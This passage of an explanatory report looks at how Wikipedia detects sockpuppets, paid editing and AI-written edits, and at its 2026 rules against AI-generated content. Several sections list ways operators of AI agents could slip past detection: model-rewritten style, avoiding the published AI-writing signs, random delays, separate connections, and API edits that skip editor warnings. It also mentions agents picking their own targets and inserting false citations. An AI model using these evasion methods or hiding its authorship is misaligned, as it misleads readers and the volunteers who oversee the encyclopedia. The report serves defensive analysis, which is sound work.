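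About a third of the evaders succeeded, meaning their new account lasted longer than the old one. They picked usernames less similar to their old ones and cut down on swearing, yet they returned to their old pages slightly more often than the evaders who failed. People can disguise how they write fairly easily, but someone who cares about a particular article still has to edit it.

The researchers trained a model on these clues and tested it on new accounts that had made only three edits. Given one evader and one harmless newcomer, the model scored the evader higher 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.85). In a separate test, the researchers gave the model an account known to be an evader's and about 50 blocked accounts that might have been its predecessor. The model ranked the right one in its top five 99% of the time.

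These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the pairs came from cases that investigators had solved, often by noticing shared pages and phrases. Evaders who changed their habits completely may be missing from the data. Niverthi and colleagues recommend such tools only as a supplement to human moderators, and only for egregious cases.

One of their design choices matters for AI agents. They left usernames out of the model because evaders can easily change them, but kept writing style, reasoning that it is harder for a person to disguise. That was a fair assumption in 2022, but an operator can now have a language model rewrite every sentence.

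### Learning from one accused account

The evasion model learned what evaders have in common, but an investigator has to recognize one particular person from a handful of edits. Raszewski and De Kock (2025) addressed this problem in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, using data from 23,610 sockpuppet investigations.

Earlier researchers had often trained their models on edits from several of a person's accounts and tested them on more of the same. This makes the task too easy, because the training data already shows how the person's edits vary between accounts. Raszewski and De Kock trained on only one accused account from each group, the one with the most edits, along with other people's edits to the same articles. They then tested whether the model could pick out the edits of the group's remaining accounts.

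One account provides little material, so they used meta-learning, in which a model practices on many small problems until it can learn a new one from few examples. A detective who has worked on hundreds of cases gets a sense of which habits tend to give people away, and can then study a new suspect quickly. The software develops something similar in a loop:

1. It copies a shared model and trains the copy to recognize the accounts in one past investigation.
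2. It moves the shared model a fifth of the way toward the trained copy.
3. It repeats this with the next investigation.

After thousands of cases, the shared model recognizes no one in particular, but a little training on a new suspect goes a long way. Raszewski and De Kock used 12,194 investigations for this practice and tested the result on 1,355 others. (The rest had too few edits or too few innocent ones for comparison.)

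On average, 69% of the edits the model flagged came from the sockpuppets (its precision). It flagged 71% of the sockpuppets' edits (its recall). Without the practice rounds, the same model had almost the same recall but a precision of 60%, so meta-learning helped mostly by reducing false accusations.

The model did this using only page titles and edit summaries, and about a quarter of the edits had no summary. Raszewski and De Kock suggest also giving it the text that editors changed, which would probably help.

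They also looked at cases in which the model did badly. In one, the sockpuppets' edit summaries usually gave just the name of the section they had edited. Many innocent editors write the same kind of summary, so the model flagged some of them along with the sockpuppets.

Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the model can't replace human investigations. A wrongly blocked editor may lose an account that took years to build, and some people have legitimate reasons for a second account, such as staying safe when they edit articles on dangerous political subjects. The researchers would use the model as extra evidence in an open case, or as a reason for a person to start one.

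### What happens when the model screens everything

It would be tempting to run such a model on every edit and let it look for sockpuppets by itself. The published figures show why this would fail. In the test, 34% of the edits came from sockpuppets. With a precision of 69% and a recall of 71%, the model must have wrongly flagged about 16% of the innocent edits. If that error rate and the recall stay the same while sockpuppets become rarer, each 100,000 edits produce these flags:

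| Share of edits from sockpuppets | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (as in the test) | 24,400 | 10,700 | 69% |
| 10% | 7,100 | 14,700 | 32% |
| 1% | 700 | 16,200 | 4% |

At 1%, about 24 of every 25 flags would point at an innocent edit. This estimate is rough because the published precision and recall are averages over many investigations, which aren't enough to calculate the exact error rate. Using the model's average accuracy of 78% gives a similar result, with an error rate of about 19% and slightly less than 4% of flags correct.

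Nobody knows the true share of sockpuppet edits. Raszewski and De Kock thought the real imbalance between sockpuppet and innocent edits was too extreme to reproduce in training, so the share may be below 1%. If it were 1%, the model could wrongly flag only 0.7% of innocent edits for half of its flags to be right. Combining many edits from one account would help somewhat, but the mistakes tend to repeat because the model will keep flagging an innocent editor whose summaries resemble a sockpuppet's.

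The same model is far more useful in an open case. If an experienced editor has picked out the suspects well enough that half of the edits under examination really are from sockpuppets, about 81% of the flags would be right. CheckUsers get a similar benefit from requiring behavioral evidence before they run a check. The rule exists to protect privacy, but it also keeps them from running checks across the large population of accounts, where most matches would be due to chance.

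Wikimedia researchers working on sockpuppets reached a compatible view. They leaned away from a model that labels accounts as sockpuppets, partly because of likely false positives, and preferred one that gives a CheckUser a list of accounts similar to a suspect. A person then decides whether any of the similarities are meaningful.

### "Same person" becomes three questions

With human editors, an investigator wants to know whether the same person is behind two accounts. If so, the accounts usually share a writing style, a set of interests and a purpose, and any of these is a clue to the others. With AI agents, these things can come apart, and the investigator has three separate questions:

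- Do the accounts have the same operator, so that one person or organization can stop both?
- Do they run on the same model, so that they tend to write and reason alike?
- Do they follow the same instructions, so that they pursue the same goal?

Agents can share a model, an operator or a set of instructions, in any combination. Two strangers may each run an agent on Claude to fix grammar, and their agents may write almost identical edit summaries. One public relations firm may run ten agents on five different models. If a hundred people copy the same instructions from a web forum, their agents will push the same claim, although no single operator could stop them all. On DseWiki, OpenAI ran agents under about 3,700 names.

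Neither of the two studies tested its method on AI agents. Niverthi and colleagues collected their data in March 2021, before language models were in wide use. Raszewski and De Kock call for tests with text from language models, since they expect that operators may use such models to disguise their style or to automate their edits altogether. The following table is therefore a judgment based on how the evidence arises, and it shows how strongly a match between two agents' accounts would suggest each kind of connection:

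| Matching evidence | Same model | Same instructions | Same operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Timing | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Choice of pages | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
| Network and browser data | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

**Writing style** loses the most value as evidence. The sockpuppets with conventional edit summaries already showed that a habit is weak evidence when many innocent people share it, and a popular model can give thousands of accounts the same habits. Human editors who use a chatbot to polish their English may also write like these accounts. Since an operator can also tell each agent to write differently, an investigator who relied on style would wrongly accuse unrelated editors and miss accounts that share an operator.

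Accounts that share an operator may make similar edits even when their writing styles differ. *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, proposes grouping accounts whose edits are very similar in meaning. It describes one user's sockpuppets, which all updated statistics, such as army sizes, in the same table of the article on relations between Russia and Ukraine, a pattern that rewording wouldn't have hidden. Similarly, AI agents that insert the same false date with the same irrelevant citation probably share instructions, however differently they phrase it. This is weaker evidence that they share an operator, and agents running on the same model may also make the same mistake independently.

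Timing can help link accounts to one operator because agents often run on a schedule. If twenty accounts start within a minute of each other every day, or all change their behavior on the same afternoon, the same operator may be managing them. A shared pause is weaker evidence, because an outage at the model provider would stop unrelated agents too. Operators can also add random delays to hide a shared schedule. When people do the editing, two accounts that never edit at the same moment may belong to one person, but one operator's agents can all edit at once.

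**The choice of pages** is the hardest clue to remove when the operator has a goal. An agent that protects a client's article must eventually edit it, just as the successful ban evaders returned to theirs. The operator can surround these edits with harmless ones elsewhere, or use each account on the target only once. Either tactic reduces the overlap between any two accounts, but the target page's history still shows many accounts with little else in common supporting the same version. Investigators of large paid-editing rings such as Orangemoody also had to look across many accounts and articles.

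Editing the same pages is weaker evidence of a shared operator when the agents choose the pages themselves. According to TomWikiAssist's blog, as reported by Gizmodo, its operator told it to edit Wikipedia but the agent chose the articles. If several agents running on the same model receive similarly vague instructions, they may choose the same subjects because of the model's tendencies. An investigator would then wrongly suspect that the agents share an operator.

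**Network and browser data** is still the most direct way to identify an operator, but it can produce false matches and miss real ones. Strangers who use the same hosted agent service may share its addresses and browser software, so CheckUser would show a match between them. A careful operator can avoid a match by sending each agent through a different home connection. The data is most useful against careless operators, who are probably common.

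Several weak clues are stronger together if they are independent. Two accounts could match in style, subjects and browser software just because they use the same popular agent product. An identical false claim, a simultaneous change of tactics and a shared home address would be much harder to explain without a common operator. Investigators could also state in their findings which connection they had established, because "confirmed" alone would suggest that one person was responsible even when the evidence showed only a common model.

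An administrator can block an agent that damages articles without knowing who runs it. Whether accounts share an operator matters when each account behaves acceptably on its own, for instance when ten agents agree in a discussion. If one operator runs all ten, this is a Sybil attack. If ten strangers run them using the same model, nobody has broken the rule against sockpuppets, but the ten opinions may be hardly more independent than if one person ran them all.

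The company that provides a model can sometimes tell which accounts share an operator, because it can see which customers' accounts sent which instructions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia and promoted a supposed expert institute. Its investigators started from AI-generated social media posts and found a much broader operation, built around a website of copied and misattributed academic work. Wikipedia's CheckUsers have no access to such records, and no company holds them when an operator runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

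## Recognizing edits written by AI

Wikipedia's volunteers don't have a model provider's records, so they have to work out from the edit itself whether AI wrote it. In 2023, several editors who had noticed unnatural writing in articles founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group that finds and repairs poor AI text. According to The Decoder, more than 200 volunteers had joined by the time German Wikipedia banned AI-generated content. The group maintains "Signs of AI writing", an advice page with examples from real edits.

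### Leftovers, style and sources

AI text is easiest to recognize when it still contains words addressed to the person using the chatbot, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing gives many other examples of leftover chatbot text. One user complained about the article on "Entertainer's Name", a placeholder they had forgotten to fill in, and another saved a citation with the web address "INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30". ChatGPT also adds a tracking code to some web addresses. The code shows that ChatGPT supplied the link, but the editor may have written the sentence and only asked for a source.

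Style is a less certain sign. Language models favor likely wording, so they tend to replace unusual facts with generic praise. In the advice page's example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". AI text also exaggerates the importance of ordinary events. One edit called the founding of Catalonia's statistics office "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain".

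These habits change as companies release new models. The advice page lists 19 typical words for text from 2023 to mid-2024, 12 for the following year and four for text since mid-2025. "Delve", once the best-known sign of ChatGPT, became much rarer in 2025. The newer lists may be shorter partly because editors had little time to study the newer models by April 2026. An operator using a current model can also tell an agent to avoid everything on the page, which is public. The volunteers who wrote the page ask editors not to fix only the style, since that hides text whose facts nobody has checked.

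Sourcing errors matter whoever wrote the text, and software can find some of them. The last digit of a book's ISBN is calculated from the others, so a randomly invented number has about a one in ten chance of being valid. A DOI, the permanent identifier of a scholarly paper, may belong to a different paper from the one cited. ChatGPT once cited a 1967 article by C. L. Fortescue, who had died more than 30 years before that date.

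An irrelevant reference doesn't prove that AI was involved, however. Between 2018 and 2023, a design problem in Wikipedia's visual editor led many people to cite the wrong medical papers by accident. For example, a list of Disney television films cited a paper on rat livers.

A real source that doesn't support the sentence citing it takes more work to catch. One AI-written passage about Edmund Burke's ideas cites page 12 of Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative*. The book exists, but a search of its text for "Burke" finds nothing.

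| Sign | How an operator can remove it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Words addressed to the chatbot's user | Delete them before saving | Nobody read the text carefully |
| Stock phrases and inflated praise | Tell the model to avoid them | AI may have written the text |
| A reference to a work that doesn't exist | Look up every reference | The claim has no source |
| A real source that doesn't support the claim | Check every sentence against its source | The claim may be false |

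An operator who removes the last sign has also improved the article. Removing the first two only makes the text look better.

People vary widely in how well they recognize AI text. The advice page cites a 2025 experiment in which heavy users of language models correctly judged about 90% of articles, while people who rarely used them did slightly better than chance. According to the page, this means an expert who tags ten pages as AI-generated has probably made one mistake. That would be true if about half the pages the expert checked were AI-generated. If only 5% were, about two out of three tags would be wrong, for the same reason that screening every edit for sockpuppets fails.

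### Automated detectors

Developers build AI-text detectors in two main ways. They can train a program to tell human passages from AI ones by giving it examples of both, much as ClueBot NG learned from sorted edits. Or they can use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, since AI text tends to contain fewer surprising words. Either kind can fail when somebody paraphrases the text. A trained detector may also miss text from a model whose writing wasn't in its training data.

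Early detectors made many mistakes. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 of them in 2023, and none reached 80% accuracy. Detectors were especially likely to mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text, because a smaller vocabulary makes their wording more predictable. In the same year, Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of the essays as AI-generated.

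The best evidence on detecting AI-written encyclopedic prose comes from Wiki Education, which checks its students' edits with a commercial detector called Pangram. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a research team ran Pangram on student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release in November 2022, without giving it the dates. Pangram classified all the edits as human-written.

The detector did worse on bibliographies and outlines, where it wrongly flagged some students' work. Wiki Education stopped sending automatic warnings for those exercises and began removing the formatting before each check. Small corrections made with Grammarly, a writing assistant, never set off the detector, but text from Grammarly's more advanced writing features did.

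These results suggest that false positives are rare in ordinary article prose. But Wiki Education isn't neutral, since Pangram's developer gave it the service for free. Edits from before ChatGPT are also an easy test, because their writers couldn't have picked up habits from chatbots. Wiki Education didn't report results by students' first language, so we can't tell whether Pangram avoids the older detectors' bias. We also don't know how much AI text Pangram misses.

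### How common AI text is, and how often it fails a check

In October 2024, Princeton researchers estimated how much AI text was entering English Wikipedia. They ran detectors on about 3,000 articles created that August, with thresholds set to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. The detectors flagged about 5% of the new articles. Allowing for false positives, the true share was about 4% if the detectors caught all the AI text, or about 8% if they missed half of it.

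That estimate is more than two years old, and it doesn't measure the articles' accuracy. Wiki Education's staff checked this for the 178 student articles that Pangram had flagged. They expected to find invented references, but only about 12 articles (7%) had any. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning the cited sources were real and relevant but didn't contain the information attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

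A sentence that fails verification can still be true, but a reader can't confirm it from the source. Wiki Education reported no similar check of unflagged articles, so its figures don't show how much worse the AI text was than students' own writing. The writers were also mostly beginners using chatbots from 2025 or earlier. An agent that opens each source before writing may do better.

Still, a search for fake references would have found nothing in 93% of the flagged articles in the review. Most of the text that Wiki Education later removed had looked acceptable until its staff opened the sources.

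### From cleanup to a ban

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors took their first strong measure against AI text by allowing administrators to delete some AI-generated pages immediately. Deleting an article usually requires a week of discussion, while a chatbot can write one in seconds. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes an editor who considered mass-produced bogus content a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

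The rule, criterion G15, covers AI-generated pages that no person has reviewed. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) lists the signs that qualify a page: text addressed to the chatbot's user, implausible references to works that don't exist, and nonsensical citations. Any reasonable human reviewer would have removed them. An administrator can't use G15 on a page just because it sounds like a chatbot.

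On November 24, 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a short guideline against using language models to create new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025), but it didn't cover AI-written paragraphs in existing articles. Complaints to administrators about AI text kept increasing, and one editor told 404 Media that editors "were being overwhelmed" (*Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*).

Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then proposed a broader rule. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) report in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* that WikiProject AI Cleanup helped with the proposal. Editors adopted the rule on March 20, 2026, by a vote of 40 to 2 according to Quartz, or 44 to 2 according to other reports.

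Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content.
- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they know that language well enough to check the result.

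Both exceptions depend on careful checking. A model asked to improve a sentence can change its meaning so that the source no longer supports it. Within a week, editors narrowed the first exception from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the wording that appears in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). 404 Media has reported on AI-translated articles with swapped sources or added sentences that had no source.

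The guideline also protects people who happen to write like a chatbot. Editors need more than stylistic evidence to justify sanctions, and should consider the person's other recent edits and whether the text follows the content policies.

By June 2026, Wikipedia's editors had added a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which lets them revert many edits by one person without checking each one. Suppose an administrator blocks someone for adding AI text to 200 articles. Other editors normally wait about a week so that the person can appeal, and can then revert the edits that match the known AI edits in timing and pattern. If the person was an article's only significant contributor, an editor can tag the article for deletion. An administrator deletes it if nobody removes the tag within five days and the case meets the requirements.

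The procedure also applies to users who have stopped editing, users who admit to using AI and agree to a cleanup, and cases in which editors reach consensus on a noticeboard. Anyone may restore the text, but they must first check all of it against its sources, fix any problems and take responsibility for it. Presumptive removal therefore lets editors remove suspect text first and leaves the checking to whoever wants to restore it.

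### Origin or accuracy

Editors have long disagreed about whether to police where text comes from or only whether it follows the rules. Those who prefer the second approach can point out that a false sentence misleads readers just as much when a person wrote it. Wikipedia already required reliable sources that support the text, and *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* acknowledges that existing content policies addressed many of the concerns about AI. Editors can also check accuracy by opening a source, but they can rarely prove who or what wrote a paragraph. If they try, they will make some false accusations, and people writing in a second language may face a disproportionate share of them.

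Some also worry that restricting AI would deprive editors of useful help. Bjork-James describes a test in which the editor Tilman Bayer asked GPT-5 to look for errors in each day's featured article for a month. It flagged 56 possible errors, and Bayer confirmed 38. The result supports letting editors use AI, but it is a weak argument against the March guideline, which still lets them find errors with a model if they write the corrections themselves.

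The main argument for policing whether AI wrote an edit is that it saves volunteers' time. Wiki Education's staff estimated that they spent far longer cleaning up the flagged articles than the students had probably spent creating them. If editors had to show that text was wrong before removing it, anyone with a chatbot could add text faster than editors could check it. Wikipedia's essay on large language models asks editors not to increase the maintenance burden on other volunteers. Supporters of the ban also doubted that chatbot users would check the output themselves. One supporter, NicheSports, wrote that almost nobody reviews AI text well enough, "but most think that they do".

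Other supporters value human authorship for its own sake and would see even an accurate AI-generated article as a loss. The editor Barkeep49 told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that Wikipedians find it important "that our content be written by humans".

The argument about time is strong, but it only justifies making somebody else do the checking. Wiki Education did this in late 2025. It removed text that Pangram had flagged, but allowed it back if the instructor could vouch for its accuracy and find each fact in the cited source. Many instructors tried and couldn't, even when students swore they had written the text themselves. A student who had written it could get it restored, so a false positive did less harm than a block would have.

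The argument also depends on AI text failing more often than human text. If agents begin to cite sources as accurately as experienced editors do, the volume of text will still strain reviewers, but they will no longer have good reason to suspect a particular paragraph just because an AI wrote it.

### Whom the ban catches

Editors can most easily confirm that AI wrote something when the user admits it or leaves obvious traces. GreenLipstickLesbian, one of the few who opposed the March guideline, argued that the guideline gives people a reason to lie about using AI. A user who discloses that AI wrote a carefully checked paragraph may have it removed, while someone who hides AI's role in a similar paragraph will probably keep it. Wikipedia also loses information when people stop disclosing their AI use. Korean Wikipedia could count the articles made with its translation tool because the software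 tagged them.

Catching careless users is still worthwhile. Someone who missed a chatbot's greeting in an article probably didn't open its sources either, so the most obvious AI text is likely to include some of the worst. The ban also lets editors remove AI text without arguing over each sentence.

A clear rule can also change the behavior of people willing to follow it. In fall 2025, Wiki Education told its 6,357 new editors not to paste chatbot output into Wikipedia, ran their edits through Pangram almost immediately, and emailed editors whose text it flagged. Only 5% put flagged text into live articles, while staff had expected about 25% from the earlier trend. In the second half of the year, 78% of the alerts were for text on practice pages or elsewhere outside live articles, so many editors got a warning before readers could see any AI text.

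The drop from 25% to 5% may overstate the effect, because the expected figure was a projection and Wiki Education had no comparison group. Also, unlike most Wikipedia editors, students have instructors who may grade their work. But the results suggest that many people use chatbots because they don't know about the problems, and that an early warning can stop them.

Since September 24, 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. This should help with well-meaning beginners, but it won't affect an AI agent that edits through Wikipedia's programming interface, which bypasses the visual editor.

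Agents were part of the reason for the ban. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person using a chatbot. The ban gives developers a clear instruction to build in if they want their agents to respect Wikipedia's rules. It does much less against an operator who hides the agent and removes the usual signs of AI writing. Editors then have to find a false claim or a bad citation, as they would with any other contributor. If they conclude that AI was responsible and block the account, presumptive removal lets them revert its matching edits together. The operator can still start again under another name.

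## Paid editing: disclosure rules and how they are enforced

English Wikipedia's rule against AI text depends largely on contributors admitting how they wrote it. Its paid-editing rules have relied on similar admissions since 2014, so editors have more than a decade of experience with a rule that dishonest people can often ignore, leaving the burden mostly on honest people.

### What paid editors must disclose

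Since June 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use have required paid editors to disclose their employer, client and affiliation. If a public relations firm assigns an employee to update a bank's article, the firm is the employer and the bank is the client. The Signpost (2019), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, lists places where the employee can disclose this, including their user page, the article's talk page and the summary attached to each edit. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline also requires paid editors to link to any accounts they use to advertise their editing services on other websites. Other editors can then compare a freelancer's jobs with the articles the freelancer has edited.

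Editors must disclose when somebody pays them for particular edits. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of use/FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure* gives the example of a professor, who must disclose if a university pays them to write about it on Wikipedia. A professor who is paid a salary for teaching and research doesn't have to disclose if the university only encourages staff to contribute in general.

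The conflict of interest guideline very strongly discourages paid editors from changing a client's article directly, even after they disclose. They should propose changes on the talk page, where a volunteer can accept or reject them, and send new articles to Articles for Creation, where experienced editors review drafts. However, the guideline is weaker than the terms of use. A bank employee who discloses their employer and then rewrites the bank's article still complies with the terms, despite ignoring the guideline.

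Each Wikimedia project may also replace the standard disclosure rule with its own. Wikimedia Commons, which stores images and other media, has done so, and its *Paid contribution disclosure policy* doesn't require disclosure.

### Why not a ban

Editors considered tougher rules on paid editing in November 2013, but all three proposals they debated failed, according to Wikipedia's conflict of interest limit proposal, which was one of the three. The Foundation added the disclosure requirement seven months later.

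One argument against banning paid editing is that only the text matters. In Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/Paid editing*, an editor imagined someone who writes a neutral article with more than 100 sources, sees it win the site's highest quality rating, and then admits that the article's subject paid $500 for it. The editor saw no reason to object, because "the 'Why' doesn't matter".

Judging an article by its text alone is reasonable if somebody has checked it thoroughly. But a client's money also affects what a writer leaves out, and a missing lawsuit leaves no bad sentence for a reviewer to find. A reviewer who knows that a bank paid for an article can search for the bank's lawsuits. Disclosure is a compromise in which editors still judge the text but know where to look for problems.

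A ban would also have affected people whom few editors want to exclude. The Next Web (2015) mentions the many museum and university employees who edit openly under their official affiliations. Because Wikipedia allows pseudonyms, editors can't check who is paying whom, so a ban would have driven out only the paid editors who admit it.

### Wiki-PR

The Wiki-PR scandal prompted the 2014 terms. Wiki-PR, a Texas firm, offered to edit clients' pages through a "network of established Wikipedia editors and admins". The Signpost's *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (2013) reported that the firm had created, edited or maintained several thousand articles through concealed accounts. The firm advertised more than 12,000 clients. Since Wikipedia articles need published sources, it also planted stories about its clients on websites that accept contributions from anyone,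 then cited those stories.

Wiki-PR's citations helped expose the firm. Volunteers had been investigating a group of sockpuppets since 2012, and they noticed that articles about unrelated people and companies cited the same few websites. They could find more of the firm's work by searching for those websites. Four customers then confirmed Wiki-PR's role to a journalist.

Administrators blocked more than 250 accounts. In October 2013 the community banned the firm, including its owners, employees and contractors. In November the Foundation's lawyers sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter.

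Wiki-PR's chief executive, Jordan French, said that Wikipedia had largely "confused us with someone else". The Signpost (2014) took this to mean the owner of another writing service, who used the first account investigators had implicated. French also said that the firm paid hundreds of editors who were real people, not sockpuppets. This would not be a defense under the 2014 terms, which require real people to disclose paid editing too. Investigators who can show that somebody paid for the edits no longer have to prove that one person runs several accounts.

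The founders stayed in the business after the ban. According to former employees, Status Labs, a second firm they had started in 2012, continued to edit clients' articles.

### Orangemoody

At the end of August 2015, English Wikipedia's editors announced that they had blocked 381 accounts in a ring they called Orangemoody, after the first account they found. According to Slate's *Wikipedia bans 318 accounts for doing clandestine brand promotion* (2015), whose headline transposes two digits, the ring's members looked for people and businesses whose drafts Wikipedia's reviewers had declined, and offered to get the articles published for a fee. Some posed as administrators. They also demanded money to protect articles from deletion, and may have been involved in some of the deletions.

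The ring could thus use the review queue, which the guideline recommends to honest paid editors, as a public list of people who wanted an article and couldn't get one. It made other edits with its sockpuppet accounts first so that they would look like the accounts of ordinary contributors.

*Wikipedia blocks 381 user accounts for dishonest editing* (TechCentral.ie, 2015) reports that the edits were so similar that investigators concluded one coordinated group had made them. CheckUser data connected accounts that had been active between April and August, though investigators suspected the ring was older. Editors blocked the accounts and deleted 210 articles, most of them promotional. The deletions affected customers, some of whom were victims of extortion, while whoever had collected the money could open new accounts.

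### Portland and a hired middleman

Wiki-PR and Orangemoody mostly left crude traces, but a more recent case involved subtler edits. In January 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* reported that Portland Communications had hired middlemen to edit articles for clients including Qatar. Portland had won its contract with Qatar in 2013, according to The Jerusalem Post. Six former employees involved in some of the work said Qatar wanted to keep readers from seeing criticism straight away. The Bureau analyzed the edits and found that they qualified negative coverage or buried it under more favorable material. Some obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Portland and Qatar didn't respond to the Bureau.

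Portland had already got into trouble over editing Wikipedia, and the middleman kept Portland's name away from the accounts. One former employee recalled, "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught."

Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that professionals know small changes last longer. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), he adds that such edits make a story credible because hardly anyone notices them. A patroller comparing the text before and after such an edit might see only a reordered paragraph whose sentences all still had sources.

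### What gives hidden paid editors away

Editors look for accounts whose work doesn't match their short record, such as one that makes a few trivial changes and then produces a complete company profile. The Signpost (2020) describes an account that began drafting an article about the American businessman Greg Lindberg one day after its first edits. This pattern doesn't prove payment, since a fan or relative could do the same, but it gives editors a reason to ask.

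A polished first draft used to be a similar clue. Beginners struggle with Wikipedia's formatting, so a newcomer whose first article had perfect references had probably written others under another name. Now anyone can get such a draft from a chatbot, so the clue is much weaker.

An account that writes about unrelated subjects, such as a dentist, a software company and a singer, in the same flattering style may be writing for paying clients. An operator can hide this pattern by discarding each account after one job.

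Slashdot's *Wikipedia Volunteer Uncovers Decade-Long Campaign That Created 335 Articles About One Composer* (2025) describes 183 accounts that, between December 2021 and June 2025, each made some unrelated edits and then created one article about the composer, in different language editions. The volunteer who uncovered the campaign called it self-promotion, which needn't involve payment, but a paid operator could use the same method. Each account looked harmless by itself, but the volunteer could connect them because all the articles had the same subject. That would not have worked if each account had served a different client.

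### A detector that did well on paper

Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia*, trained software to find these patterns. Bayer (2020), in *Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020*, reports that they used 1,006 known paid accounts from 23 sockpuppet investigations and 98 more that people had identified by hand. For comparison, they used new articles from March 2019 by editors with fewer than 200 edits whom human checkers had judged unpaid.

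The model combined facts about an article, such as its number of categories, with facts about its creator, such as the average time between edits. One of the most useful facts was the share of the creator's edits that changed fewer than ten bytes (about ten characters). Undisclosed paid editors typically made around ten tiny edits before creating a promotional article, because English Wikipedia gives accounts extra rights once they have made ten edits and are four days old.

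Joshi and colleagues' model scored a paid article higher than an ordinary one 98% of the time (an AUROC of 0.983). Its average precision was 0.91, so most of the articles near the top of its list were paid work. A version that classified editors instead of articles had an AUROC of 0.94 and an average precision of 0.92. The model also identified paid articles better than ORES, which is unsurprising because ORES is designed to detect damaging edits and a promotional article may do no obvious damage.

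The comments below Bayer's review are less encouraging. SmartSE, who had put together the dataset, wrote that the model classified half of all unseen articles as paid when last checked, though the researchers might have improved it since. If 10% of new articles were paid work and the model flagged half of all new articles, four out of five flags would be wrong even if it caught every paid article.

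The training data may explain part of the gap. Most of the paid accounts came from only 23 investigations, so the model may have learned the habits of a few firms, a risk that Bayer also raised. Another commenter expected professionals to adapt easily. An operator who knows about the ten tiny edits can make longer ones. Bri, who had contributed data to the study, replied that less sophisticated operations produce most of the work, so a tool that dealt with them would still free experts to investigate the rest. Bri's reply is a good argument for using such a model to rank articles for review, provided it flags far fewer than half of them.

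### Why anyone discloses

Paid editors who disclose the payment face delay, possible rejection and added attention, while those who hide it can publish immediately. The editor Mikec85 disclosed that a company named Apex International had paid for edits about Lindberg. The Signpost later quoted that disclosure in its report and noted that Lindberg owned the company. The reporter's job would have been harder without the disclosure.

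A simple calculation shows when hiding pays. Let *V* be what a change is worth to the client, and *p* the chance that volunteers accept it if the editor discloses. Let *q* be the chance that they discover and remove a hidden edit, and *L* the further loss to the person responsible, such as lost customers. Disclosing is worth *pV* on average, and hiding is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*. Hiding therefore pays if

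*q* < (1 − *p*)*V* / (*V* + *L*).

With invented figures of $5,000 for *V* and 40% for *p*, the results are:

| Further loss if caught (*L*) | Hiding pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| $5,000 | 30% |
| $45,000 | 6% |

The top row describes a freelancer with disposable accounts, who has little reason to disclose, and the bottom row a well-known firm that could lose other clients. Disclosure is thus worthwhile mainly for people with a reputation outside Wikipedia. Known behavior fits this reasonably well. The Next Web reported that several prominent public relations firms have signed an agreement to follow the rules on paid editing.

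News coverage adds to what a client can lose from undisclosed paid editing. *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) recommends Wikipedia's public investigations to reporters as a source of leads. A client who might not care about a deleted paragraph would probably mind a news story about it. But a middleman makes it less likely that anyone traces an edit to the firm or the client, which is why the Portland case is a serious problem for the disclosure rule.

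Disclosure also has some direct benefits for paid editors. They can argue openly for a correction, and a change that a volunteer has checked is less likely to be removed later. Some consultants sell this as a service. The Wikipedian's *Wiki-PR's Case Study in Worst Practices and What Comes Next* is by a marketing firm owner who has long promoted "white hat" work of this kind and has a financial interest in this view, but the business shows that some clients will pay for the slower method.

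Volunteers can make disclosure more attractive without catching anyone. If they accepted 80% of disclosed proposals instead of 40%, because more of the proposals were good or fewer went unanswered, every threshold in the table would fall to a third of its value. Raising the acceptance rate would take time from volunteers' other work, and they may reasonably resent spending it on a company's requests.

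Nobody knows how many paid editors comply. Editors can count disclosures and blocked accounts, but not the paid editors they never notice. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Automatically detecting accounts that do paid editing activity* asks how common paid accounts are but gives no estimate. The scandals show that some firms knowingly break the rule. Other firms promised in the agreement to follow it, but that doesn't show whether they do.

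### Whom an AI agent works for

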